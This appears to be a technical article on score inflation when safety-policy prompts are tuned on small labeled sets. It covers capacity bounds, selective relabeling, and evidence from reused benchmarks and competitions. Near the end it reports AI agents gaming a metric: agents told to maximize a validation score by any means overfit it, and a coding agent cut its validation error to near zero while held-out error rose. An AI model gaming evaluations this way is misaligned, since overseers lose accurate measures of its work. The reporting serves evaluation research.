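The voting attack and the list of exceptions both inflate the score by making the final policy depend on the particular examples in the set. A policy that can contain only a little information about those examples can't be fitted to them very closely. In their paper on reusing a holdout set, Dwork and colleagues showed that if an analysis's output can be described briefly, the analyst can have learned only a limited amount about the data, even if the analyst chooses each step based on earlier results.

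Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, turned description length into a practical estimate. They imagine an expert referee who knows everything in the field up to when the test set was created, then falls asleep and wakes up to reproduce the latest model. The model's description length is the fewest bits that would let the referee do so. With b bits there are about 2^b possible descriptions, and what the referee would build from each one doesn't depend on the test set. The descriptions therefore form a fixed list, even if the researchers found theirs adaptively, so the correction for a fixed list applies again. In its simplest form, the limit on the bias is √(0.69b / 2n), where n is the number of test examples and 0.69 converts bits to natural logarithms.

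Arora and Zhang applied a tighter version of the bound to ResNet-152, an image classifier with an error of 4.49% on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Many researchers had already tested models on those images. Arora and Zhang estimated that the referee would need a description of 426 bits, assuming that the design of an earlier network, AlexNet, did not depend on the test images. With 95% confidence, the true error is then at most 7.39%. Without that assumption, the description takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%. Years of reuse could therefore have hidden at most about 4 percentage points of error, and possibly none.

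Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, developed a similar limit for prompts. They define context capacity as the mutual information between the available examples and the complete record of the final prompt. That record includes the prompt's text, any examples chosen for it, and whatever else someone would need to reproduce the result, such as random seeds and the history of edits. Capacity measures how strongly the prompt depends on the examples, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For scores between 0 and 1, the average inflation is at most

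√(capacity / 2n)

where n is the number of scored examples, which Li and Long write as k. Choosing among M fixed prompts uses at most ln M nats, which gives the same limit as before for a fixed list.

Capacity is useful because it adds up over rounds of editing. The total is the sum of the information each round uses, given what earlier rounds have already used. Suppose that in each of ten rounds, the moderators keep the best of five edits, and the edits available depend only on their earlier choices. Each round uses at most ln 5 = 1.6 nats, so the total is at most 16. On 100 examples, the limit is 9 points after one round and 28 points after ten. If the moderators also write new edits in response to the scores, or read the misclassified posts, they use more information.

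Li and Long also proved that no better limit of this kind exists in general. For any capacity from 1 nat up to n/16, there is a task and a way of choosing prompts for which the average inflation is at least a fixed fraction of √(capacity / n). When the capacity is large but still much smaller than n, the inflation in their example comes arbitrarily close to the limit. The example is a search through about e^capacity equally good prompts for the one that happens to score highest. Real teams seldom see inflation this large, and in Li and Long's tests on real prompts the average gap was several times smaller than the limit.

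When applying the theory to golden sets, n should count only independent examples. If 100 posts consist of 50 pairs of near-copies, the limit for 50 posts applies. Capacity also covers decisions about which examples to score. A team that may drop posts after seeing the errors can raise an unchanged prompt's score to 100% by dropping every post the prompt got wrong.

### Why these limits say little about long policies

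A capacity limit is useful only if the policy can hold little information relative to the size of the set. For a written policy, the simplest way to estimate capacity is to count the characters the team wrote after seeing the examples. Arora and Zhang use about 1 bit per character for ordinary English, since much of any sentence is predictable from the words before it. At that rate, a 100-character sentence can carry up to 69 nats. The table applies Li and Long's formula to three amounts of text.

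| Text written after seeing the examples | Capacity | Limit on 100 examples | Limit on 1,000 examples | Limit on 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit of 100 characters | 69 nats | 59 points | 19 points | 2.6 points |
| Ten such edits | 693 nats | none | 59 points | 8.3 points |
| A policy of 3,000 characters | 2,079 nats | none | none | 14 points |

"None" means the formula gives more than 100 points, which is no restriction. A guarantee of less than 5 points on 200 examples requires a capacity of no more than 1 nat. Choosing among three fixed policies uses slightly more than that, and so do two characters of English.

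The 59-point figure is a limit on how much one edit could inflate a score, and actual inflation can be much smaller. In the forum example, ten edits inflated the score by 6 points. The limit is so high because it treats every character as if the team might have used it to encode facts about the golden set, when most of the text expresses what the experts already believed about cheating. Arora and Zhang's referee can correct for some of this. An informed referee might need only the hint "exempt warnings" to reconstruct a general clarification, but would need the name of the program to reconstruct a narrow exception. Even so, ten hints of 15 characters each come to 104 nats, which gives a limit of 72 points on 100 examples.

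Information limits can't establish that the inflation is small for a policy of realistic length and a golden set of a few hundred posts. They can still help a team that only chooses among a few fixed versions of the policy, or that has tens of thousands of labeled examples.

### When plausible prompts overfit less

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. It starts from the observation that prompts tuned on a training set often work nearly as well on test data. The researchers studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a dog". To simulate excessive prompt tuning, they built each text one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that gave the highest training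 accuracy.

Their explanation is that most strings of words are implausible as prompts, so a correction shouldn't treat them all equally. Before looking at any labels, they used a language model to assign a probability P to every possible prompt. A prompt with probability P then counts as if it came from a list of 1/P prompts, so natural text costs less than odd text. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most

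training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one set of tuned prompts had a training error of 2.3% and a test error of 2.8%. The formula guaranteed an error of at most 6.3%, compared with 12.8% when all token sequences counted equally. On ImageNet, handwritten prompts had a training error of 24.3%, a test error of 25.6% and a guaranteed maximum of 31.9%. These limits are very tight by the standards of the field, and they support the view that tuning a short prompt on a large dataset does little harm.

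The result holds only if the language model's probabilities don't depend on the labeled examples and the image model didn't train on them. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the second condition, because CLIP's training data is not public. The result also depends on the number of labeled examples, n, and their main experiments used large training sets. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with 20 images per class, or 200 in all, the training error was 2.0% and the test error 13.8%, a gap of nearly 12 points. The guaranteed upper limit on test error was 63.4%.

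CLIP's prompts are also less flexible than a safety policy. When Akinwande and colleagues assigned random labels to a growing share of the training images, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the search couldn't fit the random labels. A policy prompt can include an instruction to pass one particular post, which a language model can follow, but a short description of each class has no room for such exceptions.

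Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested the approach on a task much closer to content moderation. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify hate speech in online comments, with only 150 to 300 labeled examples and an optimizer that edits a prompt based on its past results. They noted that the earlier kind of guarantee becomes meaningless below about 1,000 examples. To get a tighter guarantee, they told the language model in advance that the prompt would be about detecting hate speech, which makes relevant prompts more probable. The table shows three of their prompts, with the guarantees recalculated as if each had 160 examples.

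| Prompt | Error on the tuning examples | Test error | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short question, written by hand | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64% |
| A 30-word question, tuned for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95% |
| "Is this hate speech?", tuned for the guarantee | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

Tuning for accuracy halved the measured error, from 17.5% to 8.7%, but reduced the test error by only 0.4 points. A team that reported the tuned prompt's accuracy as 91.3% would have overstated it by more than 5 points. The prompt tuned for the guarantee had a higher measured error and a lower test error than the prompt tuned for accuracy, as one would expect if a preference for plausible text prevents overfitting. However, the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance.

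The best guarantee, 47%, was still about four times the actual error, and it applied to a four-word question. The 30-word question came to 83 nats, or about 2.8 per word. At that rate, a 500-word policy would come to about 1,400 nats, and the formula would again give no limit with 200 examples. A team can reduce the total by writing most of the policy before looking at the golden set, because then only the later edits count. But a single 30-word exception, at 83 nats, would still require about 16,600 examples to bring the limit down to 5 points.

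## Unrecorded choices about labels, wording and metrics

To correct a score for selection, a team has to know how many policies it could have chosen, or how much it wrote after seeing the examples. But teams also decide which posts to leave out, which model to run and which metric to quote, and they seldom record those decisions. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In psychology they include when to stop collecting data, which participants to exclude and which measures to combine. Across about 30 articles, the cutoff for discarding a reaction time as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of those cutoffs is defensible, so a researcher who tries several can easily justify the one that gives the best result.

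Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments comparing two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. A standard test gives a "significant" result in 5% of such experiments. They then allowed some choices that researchers commonly make, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant across 15,000 simulated samples.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
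| Run one planned test | 5% |
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in different ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment in which students seemed to become nearly a year and a half younger by listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles (p = 0.040). Everything in the short report was true, but it left out that they had tested a third song, checked the results after about every 10 participants, and collected many measures besides the father's age, which they adjusted for. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

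### One analysis can still depend on the data

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem often affects researchers who ran only one analysis, even if they had the hypothesis in advance and never went looking for a significant result. They write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices made in the analysis. The usual error rate holds if the researcher fixes φ beforehand, but not if the researcher runs many versions and reports the best, which most people would call fishing. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a third case, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs a single analysis but would have made different choices if the data had been different.

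In their example, a researcher believes that Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a math test depending on whether the questions involve health care or the military. The researcher can explain an effect that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. If there is no effect in either group and the researcher tests only the group with the more striking pattern in the data, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the better one.

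The same thing can happen to the game forum's moderators. Suppose their golden set has 20 posts in each of five categories, and the policy is 85% accurate in every category. They notice that most of the mistakes are in one category, say posts full of slang, and decide slang needs a separate policy. They leave those posts out and score the policy on the other 80. If most of the mistakes had been in posts about trading, they would have found an equally good reason to leave those out. On average, the score after dropping the worst category is 87.4%, which is 2.4 points above the policy's true accuracy.

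Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, saw little difference between choices about preparing data and choices about analyzing it, since either can depend on what the researcher has seen. But Gelman and Loken said the problem is much smaller when samples and real differences are large. With 200 posts in each of the forum's categories instead of 20, dropping the worst category adds only about 0.7 points.

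### Wrong conclusions from language-model labels

Social scientists now use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets, on topics including hate speech, misinformation and political stance. They generated 13 million labels with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the same test on human labels led to a different one.

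The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels. GPT-4o, for example, found an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed an effect, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. High accuracy did not reliably prevent these errors. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

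Those rates apply to researchers who pick a reasonable prompt and stick with it. Researchers who see the results before choosing can find a false positive far more often. Averaged over its prompts, each model gave a false positive in 26% to 33% of the cases without an effect. But in 94.4% of those cases, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a false positive. When Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

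The prompt's format and level of detail accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the study's statistical model explained. Wording could still matter, because the model explained only 15% of all the variation and controlled for labeling accuracy, which is one of the main things a better prompt would improve.

Human labels helped most. Using only 100 human-labeled texts gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction gave 30% to 38%. Correction methods could bring the rate down to about 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%. Choosing the model that performed best on a human-labeled sample lowered the error rate by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

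A safety team can't apply these percentages to an accuracy score, because a few changed labels can make a borderline result significant while hardly affecting accuracy. The study applies more directly when a team uses its classifier to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether violations fell after a rule change or whether a policy has passed its launch target.

### Swapping the answer options

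Prompt details can also change which kind of mistake a safety classifier makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. The prompt asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it alone. For four models and three benchmarks, Hu also swapped the letters and, separately, reworded the instructions.

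The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, on two of the benchmarks. Ethics contains descriptions of moral and immoral actions, and WildGuard contains prompts to a chatbot, some written to get around its safeguards.

| | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics: harmless items flagged | 26% | 4% | 30% |
| Ethics: harmful items missed | 6% | 46% | 6% |
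| WildGuard: harmless items flagged | 25% | 6% | 30% |
| WildGuard: harmful items missed | 12% | 30% | 7% |

Gemma flagged too much with the original letters and too little with the letters swapped, although the policy was the same. On WildGuard, accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.5% to 82% after the swap, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the shift. On Ethics, accuracy fell from about 84% to about 75%.

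Rewording the instructions was less disruptive. Across all four models, it changed whether a model missed more than it wrongly flagged in only one of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and never for Gemma. The exception was OLMo-2-7B on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts likely to trigger needless refusals. Its false positive rate rose from 9% to 14%, and the share of harmful items it missed fell from 16% to 4%. Error rates can also change a lot without such a reversal. Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much under both versions, but its false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%.

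All four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may be less sensitive to the order of the options. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did not change their direction of error on any of the three benchmarks. A team can check its own model by running the same policy with the options in both orders. If the results differ, the team has to choose an order and will be tempted to keep the one with the better score.

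### Choices open to a safety team

A team tuning a policy prompt has at least six choices that can depend on the results:

| Choice | Examples of defensible options |
|---|---|
| Wording | Ban posts that are "intended to help" cheaters, or posts that "could help" them |
| Model version | Use the latest release, or the version already in production |
| Threshold | Flag a post at 50% confidence, or at 70% |
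| Ambiguous items | Keep posts on which the experts disagreed, or drop them |
| Headline metric | Report accuracy, or F1 |
| Stopping point | Report the current score, or make another round of edits |

Even with only two options each, the six choices give 64 possible combinations. A team may try only three or four and report that number accurately, but if it would have tried others after a disappointing score, that number is the wrong one to use in a correction. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections because nobody can tell which flexible choices, or how many, contributed to a given result.

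Dropping ambiguous items can raise a score by several points. Suppose a model using the policy gets 85 of the forum's 100 golden posts right, and five of its errors are among the 10 posts the experts disagreed on. Without those 10, the score is 80 out of 90, or 89%. That is a fair score for clear-cut posts, but the forum will also have to moderate unclear ones.

Researchers often make exclusions like this. Hu left out statements that people had rated 3 on a 1-to-5 toxicity scale, and Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Both rules depend on human judgments, so they make the test easier without singling out items that a particular model got wrong. Exclusions based on the classifier's own output are worse. *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease* found that some studies of tests for this parasitic infection had excluded blood samples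 that gave a borderline result on the test they were evaluating, which made the tests look more accurate than they were.

Changing the headline metric can have an even larger effect. The classifier scored earlier on 200 posts had an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 73% for the same decisions. Both figures are correct, but a team that chooses which one to quote after seeing them can report a score 15 points higher.

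The stopping point matters because a team is more likely to stop after a lucky result than an unlucky one. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people in each of two groups, adds one person to each group at a time, and tests for a difference after each addition. The researcher stops at the first significant result or at 50 people per group. Even when there is no real difference between the groups, this researcher finds a significant one 22% of the time. A safety team has the same freedom if it keeps adding labeled posts until the score reaches its target.

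### Correcting labels after the model disagrees

When a model disagrees with a golden label, the label may be wrong. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to use a development set to read the disagreements and correct clear human errors. When a correction is uncertain, they recommend keeping both the original and the revised label.

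Correcting a wrong label is reasonable in itself, but reviewing only the posts where the model and the label disagree introduces bias. Suppose the forum's golden set has 100 posts, 10 of them mislabeled, and the model decides 80 correctly. It makes mistakes at the same rate on mislabeled and correctly labeled posts.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 72 | 18 |
| Label wrong | 8 | 2 |

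The model matches the label on 74 posts, including those where both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore 74%, 6 points below its true accuracy.

The moderators now review the 26 disagreements. If they make no mistakes, they correct eight labels and the score rises from 74% to 82%. This is closer to the true accuracy but still 2 points too high, because they never looked at the two posts that the model and the experts both got wrong. If the model and the experts misjudge the same obscure jokes, and so share six mistakes instead of two, a flawless review gives 86%. Reviewing only disagreements can never lower the score, whatever the reviewers decide.

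Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they have just read the model's explanation for its answer. Suppose they correct the eight wrong labels but also accept the model's answer on six of the 18 posts where the original label was right. The score is now 88%, but six correct labels have been replaced with wrong ones. The table compares this model with another that is also 80% accurate but makes its mistakes independently.

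| Labels used for scoring | Reviewed model | Equally accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 74% | 74% |
| Only disagreements reviewed, no mistakes | 82% | 79% |
| Only disagreements reviewed, six mistakes | 88% | 75% |
| All 100 posts reviewed, no mistakes | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the first model seems 13 points better, although the two are equally good. A team that revises its labels around one model can therefore reject a better one. The moderators could avoid most of this by reviewing all 100 posts without seeing the model's answers. If that is too much work, they could check a random sample of the agreements, but a sample as small as 20 of the 74 would miss both shared mistakes about half the time.

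Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same problem when their reference test is imperfect. Retesting only the samples on which the new test and the reference test disagree is called discrepant resolution. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of the practice and its problems. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what additional tests found about the disagreements, but bases the panel's accuracy on the original results. A safety team can likewise list the labels it thinks are wrong and still report the score on the unrevised set.

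### When the policy and the labels change together

Some teams revise the policy and the labels at the same time. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this when they compared two wordings of each policy for their CoPE classifier. When the two wordings gave an item different labels, they kept the label that was more faithful to the main policy. They stopped when the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

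An F1 of 0.9 between two wordings can leave few posts for people to check. Suppose each wording flags 40 of 100 posts, with 36 flagged by both. The F1 is 2 × 36 / (40 + 40), or 0.9, and the labels differ on eight posts. People read those eight, and the other 92 keep the software's labels. This saves a lot of work, but any wrong label that both wordings produce stays in the set.

The team used the same process to label its training data and its held-out test set. For hate speech, CoPE's F1 was 91% on this internal test set and 84% on Ethos, a public benchmark. GPT-4o scored 87% and 84%, and LlamaGuard3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 74% and 83%. CoPE's lead over LlamaGuard was 17 points on the internal set and one point on Ethos. Bias explains only part of that difference, because the sets differ in content and policies, and LlamaGuard's built-in definitions of harm may be closer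 to those behind Ethos. Still, a high score on the internal set partly shows that CoPE learned its developers' way of labeling, as they intended.

People's standards can also change while they are labeling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. While grading the results, participants thought of new criteria and reinterpreted old ones, which the researchers called criteria drift. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an answer they didn't think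 was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Drift like this can make a model look better without any change in its output, because the standard moves toward what the model already does. But it can also improve the standard. One participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

A policy writer could object that no fixed set of correct labels exists. Moderators decide what counts as cheating as part of writing the forum's policy, and they may realize from an unexpected model answer that their first decision was wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues likewise treat a label as correct only in relation to a particular policy. If the moderators change the rule, they can no longer use the old labels to check whether the model follows it.

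This is a good reason to change labels, but the moderators have to apply the new rule to every post it affects. Suppose the golden set of 100 posts includes six about exploiting bugs in single-player games, all labeled violating. The model flags three and passes three. After reading the three it passed, the moderators decide that such posts are harmless. If they relabel only those three, the score rises by 3 points. If they relabel all six, the model gains three correct decisions and loses three, so the score doesn't change until they rewrite the policy and run the model again.

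Even with consistent relabeling, the score on these posts measures only how well the policy and the labels now fit each other. To measure how well the model follows the finished policy, the moderators can stop editing it, draw fresh posts, and have experts label them from the final text without seeing the model's decisions. The share of those posts on which the model and the experts agree is a meaningful accuracy score, even if the rule changed many times before the test. It does not measure whether the rule is good. To check that, the moderators could ask forum members to judge some of the same posts without reading the policy, and see where their judgments differ from the experts' labels.

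## What heavily reused machine-learning test sets show

In theory, a few rounds of feedback can badly distort a score. Machine-learning researchers have unintentionally tested this by developing new models against the same few public test sets for years. Their scores have been distorted much less than the theoretical worst case. But a safety team's golden set of 100 posts has few of the features that seem to have protected those test sets.

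### Rebuilt image test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that a broad range of models lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on them. In a larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they returned to the original image sources, followed the original labeling instructions, and built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

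The newest models generally lost the least accuracy on the new images. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drops, these models should have lost the most, because the most tuning had gone into them. The best ImageNet model led AlexNet, one of the oldest, by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. A harder test can also widen the gaps between strong models' scores, so these slopes don't rule out a small amount of overfitting.

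Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to distribution shift. For ImageNet, they asked at least ten online workers per image whether it belonged to its class, then built three test sets that differed only in how the researchers used the answers. All three contained correctly labeled images from the same source.

| How the researchers picked images | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy |
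|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers accepted it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most widely accepted images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A small change in the selection rule therefore moved accuracy by as much as 14 points. Workers accepted the images in the original test set only 71% of the time. By that measure the matched set was no harder, but models did 12 points worse on it, and this gap remained unexplained.

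Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the 11.7-point drop to a bias in how the new images were matched to the originals. Ten workers' judgments give only a rough measure of how well an image fits its class. Many candidate images fit poorly, so some of those that seemed to match the originals had scored too high by chance. After Engstrom and colleagues measured again and corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the drop, plus or minus 1.5, remained unexplained. Any inflation from years of reuse would have to fall mostly within that remainder, which also includes the effects of every other difference between the two sets.

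### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants can submit repeatedly but see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, distribution shift can't explain a gap between the two scores.

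*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. The submissions with the highest public scores had the most opportunity to overfit, but in the four busiest competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, the gap among the top 10% was about 1 point at most.

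Those four competitions showed traces of overfitting. Gaps too large to be chance were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first attempts. With tens or hundreds of thousands of test examples, though, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split wasn't truly random. The other four had very little test data: one had 90 public examples, two had 100 and 209 private examples, and one had recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. A golden set of 100 posts resembles the outliers more than the rest. But these competitions don't prove that small sets lead to severe overfitting, because scores on small sets are noisy anyway and the gap shrank among the very best submissions.

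Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) wrote in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that they too had expected reuse to cause more overfitting. They now consider it a smaller problem than leakage, which is when a model gets information about the test that it shouldn't have.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

On Kaggle, nobody controlled how much the contestants tuned or how they did it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which they deliberately tuned hyperparameters on test data, against the usual rule. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training a model. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset called MNIST-1D, and three yes-or-no language tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows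 from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

In each run, they randomly split a set of held-out examples into validation and test halves. They trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, then picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The gap is the difference between these two models' test scores. They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each benchmark, training 36,000 models in total.

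The halves are random and the same size, so the two winners should do equally well on fresh data on average. The average gap is therefore a direct estimate of inflation. The table shows this gap averaged over the eight designs.

| Benchmark | Classes | Test examples | Runs with no gap | Average gap | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11,040 | 48% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
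| CoLA | 2 | 1,763 | 20% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| MRPC | 2 | 750 | 13% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| MNIST-1D | 10 | 736 | 41% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| RTE | 2 | 509 | 26% | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |

When there was no gap, it was nearly always because the same model had scored best on both halves. This didn't depend on the small search budget. With 100 settings per run and 10,000 test examples, one MNIST-1D design still had no gap in 53% of its runs.

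The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but in 35 of them it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The same design ranked first under both methods on every benchmark, and the only changes in ranking were two swaps between adjacent designs with almost equal scores. Fregonara and colleagues concluded that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly.

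The comparison with run-to-run variation is less reassuring for small test sets. Inflation raises scores on average, whereas variation between runs can raise or lower them. Most of that variation comes from the limited size of the test set. For MRPC, with 84% accuracy and 750 examples, sampling error alone is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 750), or 1.3 points, which matches the measured variation. Both inflation and variation grow on a smaller set, so the inflation can be large and still look small by comparison.

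On the five benchmarks, the average gap was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation. If the same holds for a policy with 85% accuracy on 100 posts, choosing among 30 random candidates would inflate the score by 1.7 to 3.4 points. That is less than half of the 7.3 points expected from 30 independent, equally good policies. For a recall of 80% measured on 30 violating posts, the inflation would be 3.5 to 7 points. These estimates may be low, because with fewer examples, chance affects scores more relative to real differences.

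They also apply only to random search, which ignores earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that manual tuning and other methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps.

### When tuning makes the choice worse

Schneider and colleagues studied a different kind of harm, which they call overtuning, where tuning replaces a better setting with a worse one. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, it erased less than a tenth of the best improvement that tuning had achieved, and in about 20% it erased between a tenth and all of it. In the remaining 10% or so, the final setting was worse than the starting point. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the test score by less than 0.1 points.

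Overtuning varied widely among the seven collections of tuning runs, which the averages don't show. One collection had almost none. In two others, overtuning affected more than half of the runs, and more than 15% of the runs ended up worse than where they started.

One of those two collections, which covers ten yes-or-no classification tasks, comes close to the situation of a team with a small golden set. Its smallest datasets have 500 examples, and the simplest procedure holds out 100 of them for validation. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that, after a random search over 500 settings, the best-scoring setting's validation accuracy is about 3 points too high for a simple linear classifier and 5 points too high for CatBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees. With 1,000 validation examples, the estimates fall to about 0.5 and 2.5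 points. These estimates are rough because the model assumes that the effects of dataset size and classifier type simply add up.

A poor choice of final submission can hurt competition results. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which AI research agents would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points if they had chosen their final submission by test score instead of validation score. Part of that gain would have been luck on the test set.

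### Which protections a golden set has

Models developed on the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which by the earlier formula reduces the bias of the best score by about a third. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity lets researchers test at least four times as many models with the same guarantee of accuracy.

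They left open whether this holds outside image classification. Several wordings of one policy, given to the same language model, are probably at least as similar, so a team that chooses from a fixed list of wordings should have this protection. It doesn't help with exceptions written for particular posts, because two policies can be very similar and still differ on exactly the posts whose labels the team has read. Ten exceptions that each correct one golden post raise the score by 10 points without changing the decisions on the other 90.

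The number of classes also affects how much test-set reuse can inflate a score. Feldman and colleagues tested their theory by attacking ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. They used a good classifier's predictions to focus on the images with the lowest confidence and the labels with the highest probability. Their best attack inflated the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 queries. They note that an attacker who can narrow each image to two plausible labels faces what is in effect a yes-or-no problem. Every item in a safety golden set already has only two possible labels.

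The tuning studies fit this pattern. MNIST-1D and MRPC have test sets of nearly the same size, but the gap was about half a standard deviation for MNIST-1D, which has ten classes, and a full one for MRPC, which has two. The models and tasks also differ, so the number of classes may not fully explain the difference. In two of their collections, Schneider and colleagues also found more overtuning on two-class tasks than on tasks with more classes, although the metrics differed.

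Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer another explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*: successful methods are usually simple. They had an AI agent develop models on eight datasets, using validation scores as feedback. Another agent summarized the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce it from the summary and the training data. Even with the 32-token summaries, the fresh agent largely matched the original performance. A summary that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples.

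In that experiment, the agents saw only scores, and the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues also gave some agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. The advantage disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. Policy experts who read golden posts have the same kind of access, but they are trying to write a good rule, so they will probably overfit less.

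Even a search for a useful method can overfit a very small set. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and received an overall validation error after each attempt. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had kept hidden, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

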